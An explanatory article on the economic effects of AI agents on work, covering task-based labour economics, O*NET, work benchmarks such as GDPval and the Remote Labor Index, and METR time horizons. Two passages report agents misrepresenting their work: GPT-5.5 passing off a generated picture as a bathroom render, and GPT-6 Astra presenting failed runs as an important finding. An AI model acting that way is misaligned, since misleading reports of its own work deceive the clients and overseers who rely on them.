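# Economic effects of AI agents on human work: from task automation to workforce forecasts

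## Tasks, jobs and AI agents

The economic effects of AI agents on human work are the changes in output, pay and employment that follow when software can do paid tasks with little human help. AI developers and testing companies measure which tasks an agent can finish, while labour economists measure wages, hours and employment. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is over the questions that connect these measurements, such as how much of a job the finished tasks make up, whether handing them to an agent saves money, and what happens to the people who used to do them.

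### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by planning and using software tools, with little or no human help. No definition is universally accepted. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data-protection authority, refers to a report that lists around ten, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates an AI agent, which uses tools to pursue a goal with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", in which several coordinated agents divide up a longer task. The difference matters little for employment, since an employer who hands over a task wants the finished work, however many agents produced it.

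A chatbot that answers one question does much less than an agent. If someone asks how a law firm should record expenses that it pays for a client, the chatbot returns a paragraph, and a person still has to open the books and apply the rule. Developers turn the same kind of model into an agent by surrounding it with extra code, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "scaffolding". In a simple version, the code gives the model a goal and a set of tools, runs whichever tool the model selects (to open a spreadsheet or execute a script, say), feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

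*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on bookkeeping work, includes a task that shows the loop in use. The agent received a short request, with no list of files, to reconcile a fictional law firm's ledger of client cost advances with its general ledger and check whether the firm had classified the costs correctly. Cost advances are sums that a firm pays on a client's behalf and expects to recover, so an accountant records them as an asset, not an expense. The agent, running on the model Muse-Spark-1.1, listed the folders, read five tabs of a workpaper, opened the closing balances and a settlement summary, filtered the general ledger by case, and ran a script to search other cases for misplaced bills.

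After 19 turns and 41 tool calls, the agent reported that both balances were zero and matched, and that three entries worth $2,950 needed a new label. It missed the error that the task's writers had planted, which was that the firm had booked $23,500 in contract attorney fees as an expense. The agent had retrieved the bills but had not opened the addendum that governed their treatment. Its answer met 11 of the 24 grading criteria. The test dates from July 2026, and a newer model may well open the addendum. A manager who read only the final report would have found it orderly and mostly right, and would have had to go back to the files to spot the omission.

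### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling a ledger. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a bookkeeper's job might also include chasing a supplier for a missing invoice or explaining a bad month to the owner. Economists who take the task-based view study how technology affects individual tasks, because a machine usually takes over only some of a worker's activities. Research on office computers in the early 2000s gave the view its modern form by showing that computers replaced people in routine tasks and made people more useful in non-routine ones.

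Automation can change the tasks within a job or eliminate the job, and the power loom did both in weaving. Weavers went on working in large numbers after factories installed power looms, but their job became fixing stoppages and coordinating several looms at once. Hand weaving, however, became uneconomic. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that hand weavers' wages and employment fell sharply once the power loom spread, and many thousands of artisans lost their livelihood.

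Freelance work gives an early look at the same process with AI. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT developer OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork compared what people use the chatbot for with what clients pay freelancers to do. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations sampled. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Upwork postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, while those for video and animation rose by about a third relative to the marketplace. Clients seeking AI-related work also asked for combinations of tasks that had been rare before. The two datasets cover different people, so the comparison cannot show that any particular client replaced a writer with a chatbot.

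Tasks are probably easiest to separate from jobs in freelancing, because a client can buy a single task, while an employer hires someone to do a set of tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. A hospital that hires a radiologist pays for scan reading together with conversations with patients, advice to surgeons and decisions on hard cases. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists. According to notes on a talk published by Princeton, radiology is now among the highest-paid medical specialties and those with record hiring.

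This is much less reassuring if AI agents become "drop-in remote workers", able to take on a person's whole range of computer-based duties, as some forecasters expect. If one agent can do everything in the bundle, including the parts that hold it together, the cost of splitting the bundle no longer protects anyone, and the hand weavers are the better precedent.

### O*NET and what it leaves out

To estimate how much work AI might affect, researchers need a list of tasks. The standard one is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes American occupations by their tasks, required skills and working conditions. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*), or about twenty tasks per occupation. Workers and occupational experts rate how relevant, important and frequent the tasks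 are, and economists can use those ratings to estimate how workers divide their week among tasks. Researchers start from the O*NET tasks to calculate exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's work that AI could speed up.

O*NET's list of tasks changes slowly. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, 42 more than the previous release, 30.3. It also includes a separate file of 338 new or revised tasks that the staff have proposed for future data collection.

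O*NET's task descriptions can be very broad. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of computer and information research scientists. The first task listed for them amounts to studying problems and solving them with the help of hardware or software. Almost everything a software engineer does would fit that description, so there is no clear answer to whether an agent can do the task.

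Even with finer wording, the database would not record the order in which people perform tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this order affects what a firm hands to AI. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI can do the three middle steps, the data scientist can let it run through all of them and check only the report, because the steps are consecutive. If they were separated by steps that only a person could do, each would need its own check. At twenty minutes per check (an invented figure), checking time would rise from twenty minutes to an hour, although AI could still do the same share of the steps.

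Chaining also raises the risk of failure. If the AI gets each step right nine times in ten, and errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A firm therefore weighs fewer checks against a greater chance that the whole chain fails. To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed outside data on the order of tasks. They used business processes that practitioners had documented step by step, and task sequences that a language model generated for each occupation. In both, AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce, and it did a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered. These results fit the theory, but the evidence is weaker because a language model generated some of the task sequences.

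The other gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but can't fully write down. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task list can include only what someone can itemise, which leaves out much of the judgment, trust and personal relationships in a job. The economists behind the most widely used exposure scores raised the same worry about their own work in 2023. They wrote that "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated" if task lists turned out not to describe accurately how people do most of their work. A later attempt to repeat their scoring with three newer AI models found that the models disagreed most about supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work, which is roughly where one would expect a task list to miss the most.

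The accounting test has this kind of gap because Benchek and colleagues left out every task that required a person's input along the way. They acknowledge that this excludes a skill staff accountants use constantly, knowing when to ask a question and when to go ahead on an assumption. A task list is still the most practical place to begin, as long as nobody treats a count of suitable tasks as a count of jobs.

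### From finished tasks to fewer jobs

People who expect AI agents to reduce employment rely, openly or not, on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Agents can complete real work tasks.
2. Those tasks make up a large share of paid work.
3. Using agents saves time or money after checking and correction.
4. Employers adopt them.
5. Extra demand and new tasks do not absorb the labour saved.

Therefore employment falls in the affected work.

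Tawil gives a shorter version with three premises: AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will prefer it and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the loss. The longer version separately addresses how much paid time the tasks fill and whether delegation is still worthwhile after someone has checked the result. Its conclusion is also more modest, because employment among bookkeepers can fall without raising total unemployment if the bookkeepers find other work. Tawil concludes that there will be a large rise in unemployment, which requires a further claim about where displaced people go.

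Each premise can be true even if the next is false. For example, agents might complete real tasks that take up little of anyone's paid time. The accounting test covers four kinds of month-end bookkeeping but not tax, audit or external reporting, so even a perfect score would not show how much of an accountant's yearly work an agent could take over.

Delegating tasks to agents might save no time, even if those tasks fill many paid hours. In an invented example, a reconciliation takes a bookkeeper three hours. An agent does it in minutes, a person reviews the result in one hour, and one result in three is so poor that the bookkeeper starts again. The average human time is one hour of review plus a third of three hours of rework, or two hours in all, so the firm saves an hour. If a proper review means reopening the files and takes two hours, the total is three hours and the firm saves nothing.

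Employers may not use agents even where they save money. Mouchel and colleagues mention limited access, the cost of connecting AI to existing systems, and low demand as reasons a technically suitable task may still be done without AI. In some fields the law reserves work for licensed professionals, and some customers prefer a person.

Employers might adopt agents widely without employing fewer people. Employment in a line of work equals the amount of work customers buy divided by what each worker produces. Employment falls in Tawil's example of the automated checkout, where four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. The shop would need four times as many customers to employ four attendants, and faster checkouts do not raise demand that much. Legal employment could go either way. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a lawyer who no longer spends hours on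 routine document review. If the lawyer puts those hours into strategy and understanding the client, the service may get better and cheaper, and more people may buy it. But if clients want about as much legal work as before, firms need fewer lawyers.

A false premise removes one reason for expecting employment to fall, but other reasons may remain. For example, employers can cut hiring because they expect agents to do the work, before agents have saved them any time.

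Forecasts often go straight from the premise that AI can do a job's tasks to the conclusion that it will replace the worker. In June 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, backed away from an earlier claim about AI replacing white-collar workers and spoke of mundane tasks instead (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Both statements could rest on the same opinion of what AI can do, but they differ on how that ability affects jobs.

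Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argues that its speed and breadth will leave displaced workers with few places to go. In May 2026 he described a more hopeful outcome, in which AI does 90% of a job and people spend their day on the other 10%. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Amodei's forecast runs for up to five years and could still prove right, but it rested on an expectation about employers and demand that employment figures did not yet support.

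### Terms from statistics

Research on these premises repeatedly uses a few statistical ideas, including the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same workers or firms without AI. If a company adopts an agent and its staff shrinks by 5% in a bad year, when it would otherwise have shrunk by 8%, the agent reduced the loss by 3 percentage points. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate of AI's effect depends on a stand-in for it.

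A randomised trial creates a comparison group by randomly assigning some people to work with AI and others to work without it. With enough people, the groups differ, on average, only in the use of AI. In a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched teams without it on product-innovation problems. Random assignment makes such a result convincing for the people and tasks in the trial, but the result cannot show whether the company would later hire fewer people, or sell more because its products improved.

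Researchers at Stanford found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A relative decline is measured against a comparison group, so it can occur even when employment in the exposed group has not fallen. For example, if employment stays at 100 in the exposed group while it grows from 100 to 119 in the comparison group, the exposed group ends 16% behind (100 divided by 119 is about 0.84). Young people were not randomly assigned to occupations, so the figure also depends on how well the comparison group represents what would have happened without AI.

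A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. Researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales, such as essay grades and minutes per task. Suppose people take 60 minutes on average to write a report, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If AI cuts the average to 52 minutes, the effect is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4 standard deviations. If times follow a bell curve, a typical writer using AI would be faster than about 66% of the original group. The same eight minutes would be 0.8 standard deviations among writers whose times varied half as much, so an effect can be large because the writers' times were similar or because the tool saved a lot of time.

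## Capability: finishing a piece of paid work to a professional standard

An AI agent's capability is what it can finish when given a task and the files and tools it needs. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks resemble exams. In a work-like benchmark, the agent produces a deliverable, a finished item that a client or employer would pay a professional to make, such as a floor plan or a slide deck. Researchers then compare the agent's version with the standard expected of a person.

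Premise 1 of the argument for falling employment is that agents can complete real work tasks, but it does not specify which tasks, how often or to whose satisfaction. Test results vary widely. In autumn 2025, experts in one test rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5 at least as good as a professional's in about 39% of comparisons, while evaluators in another thought a client would accept its work on 1.7% of projects. In a third test, from October 2026, the best of a newer set of models scored 65%, which the researchers who ran the test still counted as failure.

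### GDPval

OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025 as a broad test of office work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. In each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those where at least 60% of O*NET tasks, weighted by ratings such as importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

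Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and a few would take weeks.

Patwardhan and colleagues based their main results on 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour for each comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated its deliverable as good as or better than the professional's. The experts could sometimes guess where a deliverable came from, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

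In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. In updated results, several models scored above 50% and the best reached roughly 74%. OpenAI has since used other tests in its launch tables. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives no GDPval score but reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that aims to cover many fields. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) still runs GDPval's tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, though this measures efficiency rather than the quality of the work.

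A deliverable that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 23% of the ratings favoured the model instead. Roughly 29% found the work unfit for use, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, for instance because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). A manager might well accept that rate, but someone would have to read every deliverable to find the unfit ones.

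Some of the losses came from errors that better instructions could fix. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made contained black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its pages to images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's score rose by 5 percentage points, partly because of that prompt. A capability score therefore measures a model together with its instructions and tools, and a firm that sets up the same model badly will get worse work from it.

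### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), a collaboration between the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere, and filtered the collection to 240 projects in 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken over 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991 in all. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

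An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, although agreement is easier when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as agents deliver more complex work.

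In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached an automation rate of 2.5%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% (20 projects) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3% (15 projects). Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between those two, but not Fable 5's much larger lead.

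An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulated. It covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

The Center for AI Safety gave each agent in this round a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, where it could take screenshots, click and type. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor where the work needed one. The budget for running the model was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center set these caps so that few attempts would reach them, but $150 is three-quarters of the $200 that a freelancer charged for the median project.

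The setup also included a "worker-critic loop". After a worker agent produced a deliverable, a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and listed the faults, as a demanding client would. The worker then revised the deliverable until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center added the loop because worker agents tended to overrate their own output.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year is fast, but it combines better models with a better setup. The 2025 agents did not have this loop, so nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the gain would remain if Fable 5 ran in the old setup. That hardly matters for judging what agents can do now, because an employer would also use the best setup available. Extrapolating the trend requires more care, since a one-time improvement in tools does not recur every year.

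Failures in the first round were often crude. In roughly 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed appearance between 3D views. A deliverable could have several of these faults. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

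### A render with no room behind it

A client can spot an eight-second video at once, but better models make mistakes that take longer to find. In one example, a GPT-5.5 project from the July round, the client supplied a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a dimensioned floor plan, furniture options and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model, so it shows the room in its true proportions.

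GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The accompanying 3D model had malformed shapes and no surface textures.

The picture would look finished in an email, but it is useless for the job because it isn't connected to the measurements. A client who wanted to move the basin or see the room from the doorway would have no working model to change, and a builder might order a bath to match the picture and find that it doesn't fit. Someone has to open the 3D file in the right program and know what a sound model looks like to discover the problem, and an architect still has to make the model.

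The Center for AI Safety used the same project to explain why it still pays people to judge the work. It had built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the one made by the agent being tested. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge's pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then tested the judge on two models that they had not used for calibration. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people passed.

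The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track which model is ahead. It can't show by how much, and dividing its scores by a fixed number wouldn't correct them, because the error was about zero for the old models and large for the new ones. The Center attributes the error to the judge lacking the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. For example, a judge that can't operate a 3D program can check only the picture. If so, the critic in the worker-critic loop has the same weakness, which would be consistent with the faked render ending up in GPT-5.5's final deliverable.

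GDPval also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement rates don't show whether a grader's errors tend to go in one direction, and the errors of the RLI's judge heavily favoured the newest models. Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat their grader as a full substitute for experts.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

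In *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), an Epoch AI researcher ran a small test in which he gave AI agents some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them.

The larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help. The score is the share of items met on a rubric, which lists the requirements Epoch would apply to a member of staff.

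Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this a failed result in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch could hand the task over only if a model scored 100%. Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The 65% probably includes the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false, however many rubric items the rest of it met. The ledger reconciliation in the accounting test went wrong in a similar way, because the work was tidy but missed one error that changed the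 answer.

Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style for charts but still produced a cluttered graphic, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task from the set, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is the clearest case in any of the three tests of a capability being put to actual use, but the score excludes it. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the average will cover only the remaining work and could stay near 65% while agents take over more of what the staff used to do.

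Newer models still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee.

### Why the scores differ

The tests differ in almost everything that could affect a score.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One task, about 7 hours for an expert | One whole project, median 11.5 hours | One regular task at a research group |
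| Context supplied | Full instructions and any reference files | Client's brief and input files | About what a new employee gets |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's version | A reasonable client would accept it | Every item on the staff rubric |
| Choice of work | Digital occupations with the largest total pay | Freelance projects, many of them visual | One organisation's own tasks |
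| Who judges | Experts in the occupation | Majority of three trained evaluators | Epoch, by the standard for its staff |
| Best score | Roughly 74% | 15.8% (July 2026) | 65% of rubric items (October 2026) |

The choice of work probably explains most of the gap between agents' scores on GDPval and the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The RLI has far more design, 3D and video work, which requires an agent to operate visual software and check the result by eye. In 2025, GPT-5 could write a good memo but couldn't model a building, so it did respectably on GDPval and terribly on the RLI. The RLI also leaves out back-end software development, because evaluators couldn't easily assess it on their web platform. Agents are good at coding, so this omission may well lower their scores.

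Which fields a test should cover also depends on its purpose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, is a mistake. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and it deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This choice is reasonable for following the leading models but backwards for forecasting employment, because many people work in government and real estate and very few design chips.

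The standard for accepting work can greatly change a result even when the work stays the same. On the RLI's all-or-nothing scale, Epoch's two leading models would score about zero, because Epoch would have sent back every deliverable. GDPval is more lenient in counting a tie with the professional in the model's favour, even if neither version is very good, but stricter in counting a usable deliverable against the model if the expert slightly preferred the professional's. Many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable, so its 39% score understates how often an employer could have used its work.

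Context is the only factor that researchers have varied experimentally. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled most to work out the missing context. Instructions in real offices are more like the shortened prompts. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work whose makers deliberately included many irrelevant files that the agent has to search through. They also used AI to make tasks harder, so it is unclear how well the tasks represent ordinary work.

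Project length matters less than one might expect. RLI projects are longer than GDPval tasks, but within the RLI the success rate does not fall as projects get longer. The next section discusses this result.

The time judges spent may also account for some of the difference. GDPval's experts spent more than an hour on a comparison, while evaluators in the RLI's first round took 11.4 minutes on average. Evaluators can reject a corrupted file after a quick look, but they might miss a subtle error in a deliverable that looks right, so the RLI's human scores could also become too generous as agents improve. Outsiders can't easily check the scores because 230 of the 240 projects are private, which keeps them out of the models' training data. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* gives the verdict "Not enough info".

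For premise 1, the RLI is the more demanding test, and it is enough to show that agents can complete some real commissions without human help. About 38 projects passed, and these were jobs that clients would pay for. Neither 15.8% nor 74% can be converted into a share of all the work in an economy, because neither test drew its tasks at random from the work people do.

### Clients, colleagues and mistakes

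In all three tests, someone had defined the job before the agent started. The RLI's briefs came from the freelancers who had already done the work, which ensured that the brief and files contained enough information to finish it. In an ordinary commission, a client may ask for "something more modern" and reject two drafts before discovering what they want. Finding out what the client wants is a large part of many jobs, and the RLI excludes projects that depend on it, such as tutoring.

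This omission can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. In a test with one attempt and no human help, the agent has to guess instead. An agent working with a person who answers its questions might do considerably better than it did in the test.

These benchmarks also leave out coordination with colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues excluded team jobs such as project management, and GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people or need extensive tacit knowledge. Newer benchmarks are moving towards testing such work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents handle changing responsibilities under an organisation's rules for a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed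 69.6% of the days, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models stayed below 20%, so the ability to produce good documents evidently does not guarantee that an agent can complete a working day.

The agent faces no consequences for its mistakes in any of the tests. A freelancer who delivers a bad floor plan may have to redo it for free or lose the client, and a firm that sends out a wrong set of accounts has to explain itself. When an agent does the work, that responsibility stays with whoever passes the work on. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Going by the experts' ratings, about 2% of GPT-5's deliverables contained such mistakes (0.61 × 0.03). The result could be an apology to one customer or, if the deliverable was a diagnosis, a patient who got the wrong treatment.

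## Capability over time: task length, reliability and extrapolation

A forecast of employment in 2030 depends on what agents will be able to do by then, and benchmark scores are hard to project. The best automation rate on the RLI is now 15.8%. If it grew again by the same factor as in the benchmark's first year, it would reach almost 100%, but if it gained the same number of percentage points again, it would reach about 29%. The scores alone give no reason to prefer either projection. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that all measures of AI have this problem because no AI benchmark has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for warming.

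METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their capability in human working time. This unit is useful for studying jobs because employers often pay for work by the hour.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR later increased the number of tasks to 228.

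METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks such as implementing a function or training a classifier. A program checks the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one very slow person counts for less than in an ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. An agent then gets the same instructions and tries each task six times.

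Next, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If p is that chance and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α is higher for more capable models and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. For an invented model with α = 3.5 and β = 0.5, log₂ t is 7 and the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 19 minutes.

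METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR does not use release dates to fit the curves, so the steady growth on the chart comes from the data.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who can find out which tasks it reliably completes will get much more out of the model than the 50% figure suggests.

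### A steady trend with uncertain levels

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

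METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and about twice what the long-run trend implied.

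The levels are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, and the November update added much longer tasks. Human times also introduce error, because METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The statistical method matters too. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

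*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, carries the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark and human times predicted by a language model, shows the same pattern. Its doubling time is 4.8 months, but it puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

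Nguyen and Fithian also question whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. On METR's tasks, those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Cleaner than real work

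METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time than to a day's work by someone who knows the project. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, so progress on these tasks may be unusually fast.

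The November update included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of agents in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which is far shorter than a working week. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

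Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measure of task length with OpenAI's internal figure, both at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's measure gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a projection from a general index of AI ability rather than a METR measurement, and the gap falls to 33 times when Naam compares the same models. Even so, a gap of 33 times is too large to be explained by uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

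### Rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, examines how success varies with task length across a much wider range of work. Progress could come as a crashing wave, with models going quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a given length, or as a rising tide, with success improving gradually on short and long tasks together.

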